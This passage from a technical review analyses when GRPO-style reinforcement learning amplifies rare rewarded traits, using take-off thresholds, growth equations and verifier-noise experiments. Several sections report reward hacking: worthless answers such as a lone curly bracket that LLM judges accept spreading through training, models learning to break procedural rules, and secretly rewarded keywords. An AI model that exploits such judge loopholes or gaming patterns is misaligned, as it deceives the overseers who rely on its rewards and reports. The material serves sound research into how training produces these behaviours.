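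Each model learned from 9 million games played by scripted players. One player switched tools at sensible moments, and another kept trying the key until it had failed four times. By changing the mixture, the researchers varied how often players chose the hammer after two failures, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, for 200 steps of 512 attempts each. Leaving the room within a step limit earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

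The models faced nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with a tool. A run counted as having taken off if the model became clearly more likely to make the switch for more than half of the rules. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 decisions in the games, none of 90 runs took off. Training even cut the hammer's small starting probability by a quarter to a half, because choosing the key kept winning.

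Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds of take-off from the starting model. For every group in a planned run, they calculated the chance that at least one attempt would switch at the right moment and win, and added these chances up. With about 10 expected successful groups, one run in ten took off. About 35 gave even odds, and about 80 gave nine in ten. The curve they fitted to 400 runs, with $D$ as the expected number of successful groups, is

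$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1-\exp\!\big(-\exp(-5.75+3.47\log_{10} D)\big).$$

A successful group must contain a win with the new action. This is slightly different from being informative, but the numbers of successful and informative groups are nearly equal when the action is rare and usually works.

With 102,400 attempts in total and the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. The number of groups explains this difference, since the number of attempts was the same. Larger groups make less use of each sighting, because a second win in a group adds little to the first. They also leave fewer problems. There were only 400 groups of 256, and with a changed lock in 5% of games, about 20 of those groups offered any chance to win with the hammer. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each,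 all 10 runs took off.

For a trait that could appear on any task, group size matters less. At a trait rate of 0.1%, the same budget yields about 102 informative groups in groups of 4 and about 90 in groups of 256. The loss becomes large only when a group is likely to contain several rollouts with the trait. At a rate of 1%, for example, the budget yields about 1,010 informative groups in groups of 4 but only about 370 in groups of 256.

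Longer runs could also learn actions that were sampled less often. No run had learned the switch when it was sampled at one decision in 232, but with four or eight times the budget it took off in 15 of 20 runs, close to the 15.1 the curve predicted. The extra budget helped less when it was broken up by restarts. When the researchers split a fixed budget into eight fresh starts from the base model, 3 of 10 seeds took off at least once, compared with 9 of 10 when they spent it on one continuous run.

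Learning also carried over to rules on which the model had never tried the new action. In one run, the model never used the hammer on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules share one underlying pattern, so a success on any of them strengthens the switch on all, but they did not look inside the models to check. If a coding trait works the same way, a trainer cannot assume a task is safe because the trait never appears on it, since how often the trait appears across all tasks matters more.

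The threshold of 35 is specific to this world and training recipe. The researchers changed the recipe in twelve ways, with models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters and 910 runs in all. The number of groups always predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems, but the number of groups needed varied. Lower learning rates, or a simpler optimizer than Adam, doubled or tripled it. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplied it by about 1.5, and model size made no detectable difference.

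### Starting rates in larger models

Clay and colleagues tested the same dependence in ordinary pretrained models by rewarding them for producing one exact line from a film. The reward was all or nothing, apart from a deduction for extra words.

| Model | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
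| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line quickly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, although they measured a twentyfold rise to 10%. The model did not learn the line reliably, but it may have been partway through a slow start when the run ended.

These four models differ in more than their starting rates, so a comparison within one model is more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on the line, which raised its starting rate from 0.31% to 7.96%. The same reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 92.5%. When they suppressed the line to a measured rate of zero in each model, it did not return in any of them.

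They also tried a denser reward that gave partial credit based on how few character edits separated the output from the target. It raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 7.0%, but Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. The effect was stronger on a competition mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts at the start, 10.2% after training on right-or-wrong rewards, and 92.2% after training with credit for five intermediate steps. A version of the model with a suppressed starting rate earned more partial credit as training went on but never reached the answer.

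So denser rewards made the barrier much lower but did not always remove it. The mathematics result is also evidence against a universal minimum rate, since 3.9% was not enough there while 3.5% was enough for the film line. For a bonus, it matters whether the environment gives part of it for part of the trait. If a program gets 0.01 only when every function has a comment, the policy must first write such a program by chance. If it gets a share of the 0.01 for each commented function, programs with one or two comments already get more reward than programs with none, so the complete trait can start out much rarer and still be learned.

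### Whether any trait is rare enough to be safe

These failures seem to contradict a simple argument that even the rarest rewarded trait should become dominant, given enough training. A language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, so if responses with the trait earn more reward on average, training should keep raising their probability.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a policy with three possible actions and two rewards that count equally. Training always ends with the action that earns its reward more reliably, whatever the starting probabilities. The proof replaces each sampled group with its average effect and lets the number of updates go to infinity. That average includes groups so improbable that a real run would never draw one, so the theorem establishes the eventual outcome but not whether 200 or 2,000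 updates would make any progress toward it.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, such as a single curly bracket. The untrained model produced these in 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, a run of 300 steps with 256 responses each would contain about eight, and none of the patterns took over. The researchers then raised the starting rates by adding the patterns to earlier fine-tuning data. The patterns that took over had first collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses, and in the main experiment no pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewarded responses per step took over within the 300 steps.

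Among the patterns that did, the time needed was inversely proportional to how often rewarded responses appeared at the start. If this held for the untouched model, its patterns would need a run about 70 times longer, or some 20,000 steps, which Lyu and colleagues did not try. But the extrapolation agrees with the puzzle experiments, in which a switch that looked undiscoverable needed only more attempts. Whether a trait counts as rare therefore depends on the number of rollouts. With the puzzle's figure of 35 groups as an illustration, a trait with a rate of 0.034% would have even odds in a run of 102,400 rollouts, and one with a rate of 0.00035% would have even odds in a run of ten million.

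Training may make a trait rarer before the trait appears in any sample. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses some rare kind of right answer. For a model that solves 60% of attempts and shows the trait in 1% of its correct ones, this happens in 94% of groups of eight. Training on such a group makes the correct answers in it more likely, and part of that added probability comes from the correct answers it missed. In a simulation with 10,000 correct responses, the total probability of being correct rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small fraction of those responses. The simulation probably overstates the danger to a trait such as commenting, because thousands of different programs share it and reinforcing one makes the others more likely. Egashira and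 colleagues found that even rare phrases spread if they tended to accompany correct answers.

Failing to see a trait before training is weak evidence that it is too rare for training to reinforce. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a study of how models learn to break procedural rules when doing so is rewarded, reports one violation that rose from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48, and another that rose from 0 of 36 to 32 of 36. After zero sightings in 36 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. Putting the rate below 0.034% at the same confidence would take about 8,800 rollouts without a sighting.

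### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

These results bear on a long-running dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. The best-known evidence that it does not comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but with many attempts their untrained versions overtook them. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that 0–1% of the problems on two mathematics benchmarks in that work were solved only by the trained model. On this view, training increases the frequency of solutions the model could already find and loses some of the rarer ones.

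*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that a model can build chains of reasoning that were absent before by getting better at simple steps. Clay and colleagues attribute the apparent limit to all-or-nothing rewards. Their strongest cases still started with success rates above zero, however, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that a rare behavior that quickly becomes common is easy to mistake for a new one. It proposes checking whether the untrained model produces the behavior when sampled many more times. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved and says the outcome depends on how close the starting model already is to success.

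The puzzle experiments support that last position, because the same algorithm made a rare action rarer on a small budget and widespread on a larger one. The disagreement matters little for a bonus on comments or library choice, because the model can already produce these traits and amplification alone is enough to make them habits.

### From full rewards to a small bonus

Sanchez-Corcuera et al. and Clay et al. both rewarded the main task. In one study the rare action won the game, and in the other the rare string was the whole assignment. In both, a success earned a full point more than a failure. Neither study tested a bonus of 0.01 on top of correct work, so applying their counts to that case is an inference.

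The inference is most plausible for all-correct groups under standard GRPO. One commented program among eight correct ones gets the same advantage there as one success among seven failures. These groups are the ones to count, and how many there are depends heavily on how well the policy solves its tasks. For the run of 12,800 groups, with a trait unrelated to correctness, the expected numbers are:

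| Share of attempts solved | Informative all-correct groups at $p=0.1\%$ | At $p=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 17 |
| 90% | 44 | 426 |
| 99% | 94 | 912 |

With division by the standard deviation, the puzzle models needed roughly 50 successful groups for an even chance of learning the trait. By that standard, a trait that appears in 0.1% of attempts would have almost no chance while the policy solves 60% of attempts, but a good chance once it solves 99%. The chance would rise if the policy improved during the run.

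Mixed groups contribute far less because the trait's lead in them is only about 0.02, and a single wrong answer that shows the trait pushes it down by much more. Lyu and colleagues saw a related effect with full-sized rewards. On easy problems, where the judge already accepted about two thirds of responses, no worthless pattern took over, even with more than nine expected rewarded responses per step.

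Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the bonus produces a lead of 0.01 in every group, and no group resembles the successful ones in the puzzles. A few dozen informative groups would be far too few, and the outcome would depend on how quickly such a small lead compounds.

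## Estimating how fast the trait grows

A lead of 0.01 has little effect in a single update, but the gains compound because an update that raises the trait rate also makes the trait more common in the next batch. The total gain in one run depends on the starting rate, the lead and the learning rate. A model with only two possible responses is enough to calculate it.

### Two growth equations

Suppose every rollout either shows the trait, with probability $p$, or does not, and that a single adjustable number $z$, the log-odds, controls the choice:

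$$z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p).$$

Let $D$ be the expected advantage of a rollout with the trait minus that of a rollout without it. Let $h$ be the learning rate, meaning how far a push of size one moves $z$ in one update. The policy gradient multiplies each rollout's advantage by the derivative of its log-probability, which is $1-p$ for a rollout with the trait and $-p$ for one without. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

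$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h\big[p\,(1-p)\,A_{\text{trait}}-(1-p)\,p\,A_{\text{plain}}\big]=hD\,p(1-p),$$

where $t$ counts updates. Multiplying by $dp/dz$ turns this into the growth of the trait rate, here called the softmax form:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=hD\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

A rare trait grows slowly for two reasons. At $p=1\%$, it appears in only one rollout in a hundred, so $z$ gets few pushes. A given change in $z$ also moves a probability of 1% far less than a probability of 50%.

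The replicator equation, which evolutionary game theory uses for populations of competing types, contains the factor only once:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=hD\,p(1-p).$$

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the two equations and points out that the extra factor makes softmax policy gradients very slow to raise the probability of an action that has become rare. A training method follows the replicator form if each update maximizes the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Such an update multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{hD}$, so $z$ rises by $hD$ whatever the value of $p$.

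With sampled rollouts, the replicator update would require giving rare responses extra weight. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the correction for how often an action is sampled cancels out of the softmax update but stays in the replicator update, making it noisier. A trait that appears in 1% of responses would get 100 times the weight each time it appeared. GRPO and PPO don't add this weight, so the softmax update is closer to what they do.

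### From 1% to 50%

Integrating the two equations gives the number of updates between any two trait rates. For the replicator form it is the change in $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divided by $hD$. For the softmax form it is the change in

$$2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\frac1p+\frac1{1-p},$$

again divided by $hD$.

| Growth equation | Updates from 1% to 50% | Updates from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator form | $4.6/(hD)$ | $6.9/(hD)$ |
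| Softmax form | $108/(hD)$ | $1{,}013/(hD)$ |

With a lead of 0.01 and an illustrative $h=0.1$, a trait that starts at 1% needs 4,600 updates in the replicator form and 108,000 in the softmax form. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs 6,900 and about a million. Making the trait ten times rarer at the start therefore multiplies the time by 1.5 in the replicator form and by nearly ten in the softmax form. Experiments by Lyu, Zhao and Qin support the softmax form on this point, since the time their patterns took to spread was inversely proportional to the initial frequency of rewarded examples.

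Both equations give an S-shaped curve when plotted against updates, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow approach to 100%. The slow start is much longer in the softmax form. There, the trait takes 108 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%, with 51 spent getting from 1% to 2%, 44 from 2% to 10% and 13 from 10% to 50%. While the trait is rare, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, whereas in the replicator form every early doubling takes the same time. A chart of the trait rate would look flat for most of the run and then turn upward, so a run that stopped on the flat part would look as if the bonus had no effect. A chart of the log-odds would show the growth earlier, if the trait appeared in enough rollouts to be measured.

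### When the size of the bonus cancels

These times assume a constant $D$. In all-correct groups under standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus, and $D$ depends only on how common the trait is. With $p$ as the share of the group that has the trait, the advantages worked out earlier are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so

$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=h\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}.$$

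Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this equation for GRPO with a perfect pass/fail verifier, where it describes the share of correct answers. In all-correct groups, then, the trait grows as if it were itself the verified goal. Their closed-form solution, rewritten for a growing trait, is

$$p(t)=\frac12+\frac12\,\frac{x}{\sqrt{4+x^2}},\qquad x=\frac{2p_0-1}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}+\frac{ht}{2}.$$

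The trait reaches 50% when $x$ reaches zero, which takes $19.7/h$ updates from a start of 1% and $63/h$ from 0.1%.

This result assumes a group large enough to match the policy's trait rate exactly. With eight rollouts and a trait rate of 1%, more than 90% of groups contain no example of the trait and contribute nothing to its growth. Averaging the GRPO update over all possible groups of eight gives about $44/h$ from 1% and $390/h$ from 0.1%, so starting from a rate ten times lower again takes almost ten times as long. These figures also assume that every rollout in every group is correct. If the policy solves 90% of attempts, only 43% of groups are all correct, and $44/h$ becomes roughly $100/h$.

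With Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, a bonus of 0.01 gives $D=0.01$, and the trait takes $10{,}800/h$ to grow from 1%. This is about 250 times as long as with the division in all-correct groups.

$h$ depends on the model, the optimizer and the trait, so it isn't listed in any configuration file. But correctness follows the same equation as the trait, so its growth can be used to roughly estimate the trait's. With groups of eight, correctness takes about $6.4/h$ updates to go from 10% to 50%, a seventh of the time the trait takes to go from 1% to 50%. If a model's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 10% to 50% in 50 updates, the trait would need around 350 all-correct updates. Commenting functions is probably easier to learn than solving the tasks, so the true time may well be shorter.

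### Why a real model fits neither equation

A language model chooses tokens one at a time, using the same weights for every task, and no single number controls whether it comments its functions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) express the change in a response's log-probability on one task exactly as a sum of contributions from responses on every task, each scaled by how similarly the two responses depend on the shared weights. Rewarding a response on some tasks therefore makes it more likely on others too, while rejecting it makes it less likely.

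They tested this on a small transformer that learned single-digit multiplication while the verifier also accepted a fixed wrong answer. When that wrong answer was the same for every task, its share of rewarded responses rose by an average of 60 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.003. At 0.001, the average rise was 3 points, which was too noisy to distinguish from zero. In the two-response equations, tripling the learning rate only makes the share follow the same curve three times as fast. Those equations don't apply directly to the transformer, because it was trained with Adam, whose steps depend on earlier ones.

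Having more than two options can change the direction of the early movement as well as its speed. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy came close to optimal in 100 iterations. When those two starting rates were swapped, the policy first moved toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape it.

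The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the trait's growth, and neither equation includes this limit. The penalty behind the replicator form is different because it measures distance from the current policy and so never accumulates. If $\beta$ is the weight of the ordinary penalty and nothing rescales the rewards, the best attainable policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. For two correct responses that differ only in the trait, this factor is $e^{b/\beta}$. With a bonus of 0.01 and $\beta=0.01$, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, and a trait that starts at 1% levels off at 2.7%. With $\beta=0.001$, the factor is 22,000 and the trait ends above 99%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a related result for training on human preferences, in which the shift in a behavior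 scales with its reward gap times $p(1-p)$, so a very rare behavior changes little.

$D$ includes any link between the trait and correctness, which complicates the estimate in practice. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded rare three-word phrases, the phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers became even rarer.

The equations are therefore better for comparing setups than for predicting the update at which a trait will start growing quickly. They show how much a lower starting rate or removing the standard deviation slows growth, but the time scale has to be measured from the run itself.

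### GRPO as natural selection

Rad and colleagues developed their model to find out how much verifier error RLVR can tolerate. They treat each task as a choice among a handful of recurring solution methods, some correct and some not. GRPO raises the probability of methods that score above the group's average and lowers that of the others, much as natural selection changes the makeup of a population. For random scoring errors, the share $w$ of incorrect responses follows

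$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-h\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ is the expected reward difference between correct and incorrect responses. Apart from the leading minus sign, everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the outcome. Incorrect responses die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. The size of $J$ affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that at $J=0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path.

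The puzzle models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed the same dependence on sign. Before training, the models switched from the key to the hammer in 22% of cases after one failure and in 56% after two. Switching helped only after the second failure, and GRPO lowered the rate after one failure to 10% and raised the rate after two to 77%. The models sampled both actions often.

The version that matters for a bonus uses "with the trait" and "without it" in place of "correct" and "incorrect". In this version, the flaky test from earlier has a $J$ of 0.01. It gives the trait an average lead of about 0.03, so in the softmax form the trait needs $3{,}600/h$ updates to grow from 1% to 50%. An explicit bonus of the same expected size needs about an eightieth as many updates in all-correct groups. Both setups favor the trait, but a run might be long enough for only the explicit bonus to establish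 it.

### The code-generation experiment

To test their model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using standard GRPO with groups of eight and no penalty for drift. They randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen error rates and ran each condition five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

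| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose in every condition with a positive $J$, hardly moved when $J$ was zero and collapsed when $J$ was negative, so the direction of change reversed where the model predicts. Even training with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs improved the policy.

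The evidence on speed and endpoints is weaker. After 1,410 updates the noisier runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up. The two runs at $J=0.3$ ended 1.4 points apart. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ was also much larger than the gain at $J=0.3$, although the equation makes speed proportional to $J$. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may have written longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a clearer exception, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though $J$ is 0.4 in that case and the theory predicts only slower learning.

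The experiment supports the general principle that a weak but consistent difference in expected reward can steer GRPO, but it did not test a bonus on correct answers. Every error was random, so two correct programs always had the same expected reward, and the smallest nonzero $J$ was ten times a bonus of 0.01. The researchers also did not measure how often any style or method appeared among the correct programs.

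### Winner-take-all among correct solutions

Rad and colleagues' theory does cover competition among correct solutions, and predicts that one of them wins even when all earn the same reward. If $y_i$ is the share of correct responses that use method $i$, then

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt}\;\propto\; y_i\Big(y_i-\sum_k y_k^2\Big).$$

A method's share grows only if it exceeds the sum of all the methods' squared shares. With three methods at 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 38%, so the first method's share grows and the other two shrink. The method that starts out most common takes over, and the shares change more slowly as the policy has fewer wrong answers left to improve on.

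The cause is the extra factor of $p$ in the softmax form. Each correct method gets the same advantage, but the most common one gets it more often, so its share grows relative to the others. Under the replicator form, equally rewarded methods keep their relative shares, and only sampling noise changes them. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a policy that mixes several fixed policies. Inferior components vanish, and among equally good components, those that start with more weight grow faster.

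This effect can work against a rare trait that has a bonus. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for two outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, $p_j$ and advantages $a_i$, $a_j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j .$$

Suppose the policy solves 60% of attempts and 1% of its correct programs have comments. With a bonus of 0.01 and no division by the standard deviation, commented correct programs have an advantage of 0.41 and plain correct ones 0.40. Multiplied by the programs' probabilities, these advantages become 0.002 and 0.24, so the commented share of correct programs shrinks even though commented programs earn more. In this model, that share would start to grow only when the failure rate fell below about one attempt in 5,000. Standard GRPO would make this threshold easier to reach, because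 dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the bonus in groups where every attempt is correct.

The calculation treats commented and plain programs as separate outcomes, each with its own adjustable number. If the model instead learns commenting as a habit that applies to any program, the reward for correctness favors neither version, and only the bonus changes how often the model comments, as in the two-response equations. A real model probably falls between these cases.

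Experiments confirm that this concentration occurs. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) ran GRPO on a small artificial policy with three correct outputs. It converged on the output that was most likely at the start, and when all three were equally likely, it converged on one at random. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied language models on tasks with many valid answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, training reduced the variety of correct answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way; after training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. d'Aliberti and colleagues counted programs as different when they returned different valid results, so their figures do not show whether style narrows equally.

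A trait that is already common among correct answers may become nearly universal without any bonus, so its growth during training alone doesn't show that an environment rewards it.

### Steady pushes and random ones

In any single update, luck affects the trait far more than a small bonus does. The update favors or disfavors comments depending on whether the few commented programs in the batch happen to be correct. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in a population's makeup from one generation to the next. The typical size of this random effect falls with the square root of the number of rollouts in a group.

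Over many updates, the bonus gains on luck because its pushes all point the same way. After $n$ updates, steady pushes of size $\delta$ add up to $n\delta$. Random pushes of typical size $s$ partly cancel and add up to about $s\sqrt n$. The two totals are equal at

$$n=\Big(\frac{s}{\delta}\Big)^2 .$$

If the random pushes are 20 times larger, the steady ones catch up after 400 updates and are twice as large after 1,600.

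The following estimates of the ratio use the two-response model with 512 rollouts per update, a bonus of 0.01, no division by the standard deviation and a trait unrelated to correctness. If the policy solves half its attempts, the bonus's total push matches that of chance after about 80 updates when the trait rate is 50%, but only after about 2,000 when it is 1%. If the policy solves 90%, a trait rate of 1% requires roughly 220 updates, because correctness then varies less between rollouts. The trait may still be rare at that point, since the total push may be tiny.

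The square-root rule also assumes that the random pushes are independent and that nothing amplifies them. Winner-take-all competition breaks that assumption. Lochab and colleagues saw this when their policy started with equal probabilities. Chance made one answer more common early on, and later updates reinforced it. Two runs with the same bonus can therefore end differently, especially if the trait starts out rare.

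## Judging whether the bonus is large enough

The growth equations assume a positive lead. A trait that makes some programs fail may not have one, because each extra failure loses a full point while each success gains only the bonus.

### The break-even point

Let $q_T$ be the share of responses with the trait that are correct, and $q_N$ the share among the others. The trait has the higher expected reward when

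$$q_T(1+b) > q_N,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b>\frac{q_N}{q_T}-1 .$$

If the trait lowers accuracy from 80% to 79%, the bonus has to exceed about 0.013 for the trait to grow. The same one-point loss requires a larger bonus on hard tasks. If accuracy falls from 20% to 19%, the bonus has to exceed about 0.053. A trait that raises accuracy grows without any bonus.

This condition holds for methods that keep rewards on their original scale, such as Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO can favor traits that fall well short of it. Suppose plain rollouts are correct 80% of the time and one rollout in a group of eight shows the trait. If all eight are correct, which happens in about a sixth of such groups, the trait's advantage is +2.65 however small the bonus. A one-point loss of accuracy, by contrast, changes the outcome in only one group in a hundred. Averaged over all possible groups, a rare trait with a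 bonus of 0.01 gains as long as its accuracy stays above about 63%. To keep growing until nearly every rollout shows it, the trait needs a little over 70%. In this calculation GRPO gives up almost ten points of accuracy for a bonus worth a hundredth of a correct answer. (A real model may learn to show the trait without the mistakes, which would make the loss temporary.)

The break-even point also moves as the policy changes. Lyu and colleagues saw this with language-model judges that accepted certain worthless answers. In one run, they blocked the leading pattern by rule and predicted that text imitating a system message would replace it. The judge accepted that text on 30% of problems, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output. The pattern had almost no advantage and did not become more common, while a rarer one spread instead.

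In another test, each run had two planted patterns, one that was common and one that the judge accepted more often. In four of these runs, the common pattern spread first, though the judge accepted it only 61% or 69% of the time. In three of the four, the other pattern, accepted 86% or 90% of the time, had replaced it by step 300. Once the common pattern filled most groups, its acceptance rate became the average that the other pattern had to beat. Frequency decided which pattern spread first, and the size of the reward mattered more later.

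### Luck and the drift penalty

A trait above break-even can still lose to chance in a short run. With $n$ rollouts, trait rate $p$ and reward spread $\sigma$, the measured difference in reward between responses with and without the trait has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} .$$

For a trait rate of 10%, a spread of 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.01, the gap equals its standard error after about 28,000 rollouts. That estimate is too low for a bonus of 0.01. A spread of 0.5 means that the policy solves about half its attempts, so the bonus produces a gap of only 0.005, which raises the number to 111,000 rollouts. The number falls to about 12,000 at a success rate of 90% and 1,100 at 99%.

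Solving the formula for the bonus gives the size at which its effect would just equal that of luck over a whole run. The table gives this bonus size for 102,400 rollouts, as in the run considered earlier, assuming the trait rate stays constant and the trait doesn't affect correctness.

| Share of attempts solved | Bonus equal to luck at $p=1\%$ | At $p=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.010 |
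| 90% | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 99% | 0.003 | 0.001 |

A bonus smaller than these figures still makes the trait more likely to rise than fall. Over many runs the trait would rise on average, but it could easily fall in a single run. The figures also apply only without division by the standard deviation. In an all-correct group under standard GRPO, correctness does not vary, so it adds no noise to the comparison.

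The penalty for moving away from the starting model sets a firmer limit. The odds of the trait can grow by at most a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, so a trait that starts at 1% can reach 50% only if $b$ is at least $4.6\beta$. That is 0.046 for $\beta=0.01$ and 0.0046 for $\beta=0.001$. (GRPO's division weakens this limit in all-correct groups, where the lead is at least 2 whatever the bonus.) In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a study of hidden markers in training documents, reward models favored marked responses by about 0.5, but only 17–23% of that preference reached the trained policy. The researchers consider this consistent with such a penalty.

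### Prime Intellect's hidden keywords

The experiments closest to the case of a rewarded but irrelevant trait are in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training and a public hub of environments, trained Llama 3.2 1B to write short texts and secretly rewarded one word. Each run had 100 steps with a batch of 128. The reward was

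$$r=(1-w)\cdot\text{visible}+w\cdot\text{hidden},$$

where "visible" is the score for the stated task, from 0 to 1, and "hidden" is 1 if the word appears. The prompt never mentioned the word.

A perfect response earned 1 with the word and $1-w$ without it, which corresponds to a bonus of $b=w/(1-w)$. The runs show how the starting rate and the difficulty of the task affect growth, but not how large a bonus has to be, because Prime Intellect does not state the value of $w$ for them. Responses that failed the task also earned the reward for the word, whereas the bonus $b$ goes only to correct ones.

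In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest with no other constraints, and each run rewarded a different word. The table shows how many steps each run took until half the stories contained its word, alongside the predictions of the growth equations from earlier. Each equation has one unknown constant, set here so that its prediction for "forgotten" matches the measured number of steps.

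| Word | Starting rate | Observed steps to 50% | Replicator form | Softmax form | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 147 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 218 | 62 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 431 | 88 |

"Tuesday" was at 47.7% when its run ended, so it would probably have crossed 50% within a few more steps. In separate runs that rewarded "silver", the word stayed near 0% for a while and then climbed to about 50% in roughly 20 steps.

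For the rare words, the softmax form with a constant lead predicts a wait that is far too long, and the replicator form predicts one that is too short. The equation for GRPO in large groups comes closest overall. That would be consistent with normalization enlarging the reward, but Prime Intellect does not report which normalization it used. The data are also too limited to decide between the equations, with only one result per word and no repeat runs. The starting rates match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 in 640 samples, and one occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

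The words also differ in how well they suit the story. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a key or the color of leaves, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the rates of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points each, with "iron" up 20 and "seven" up 12, because the model began to write a different kind of story. Some of the delay for "Tuesday" may come from its poor fit rather than its rarity.

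At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times in 12,800 responses, so the model had examples to learn from. A word a hundred times rarer would probably not have appeared at all. Prime Intellect's conclusion that no word is too rare to spread therefore goes further than the runs support.

### When the main task stops competing

In a second set of runs, the model had to write a short text on a topic such as exercise and follow up to nine rules, such as writing exactly five sentences and using no commas. The hidden word was "silver". Prime Intellect changed how the rules counted toward the visible score but kept the hidden reward the same.

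| Visible score | Its course during training | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

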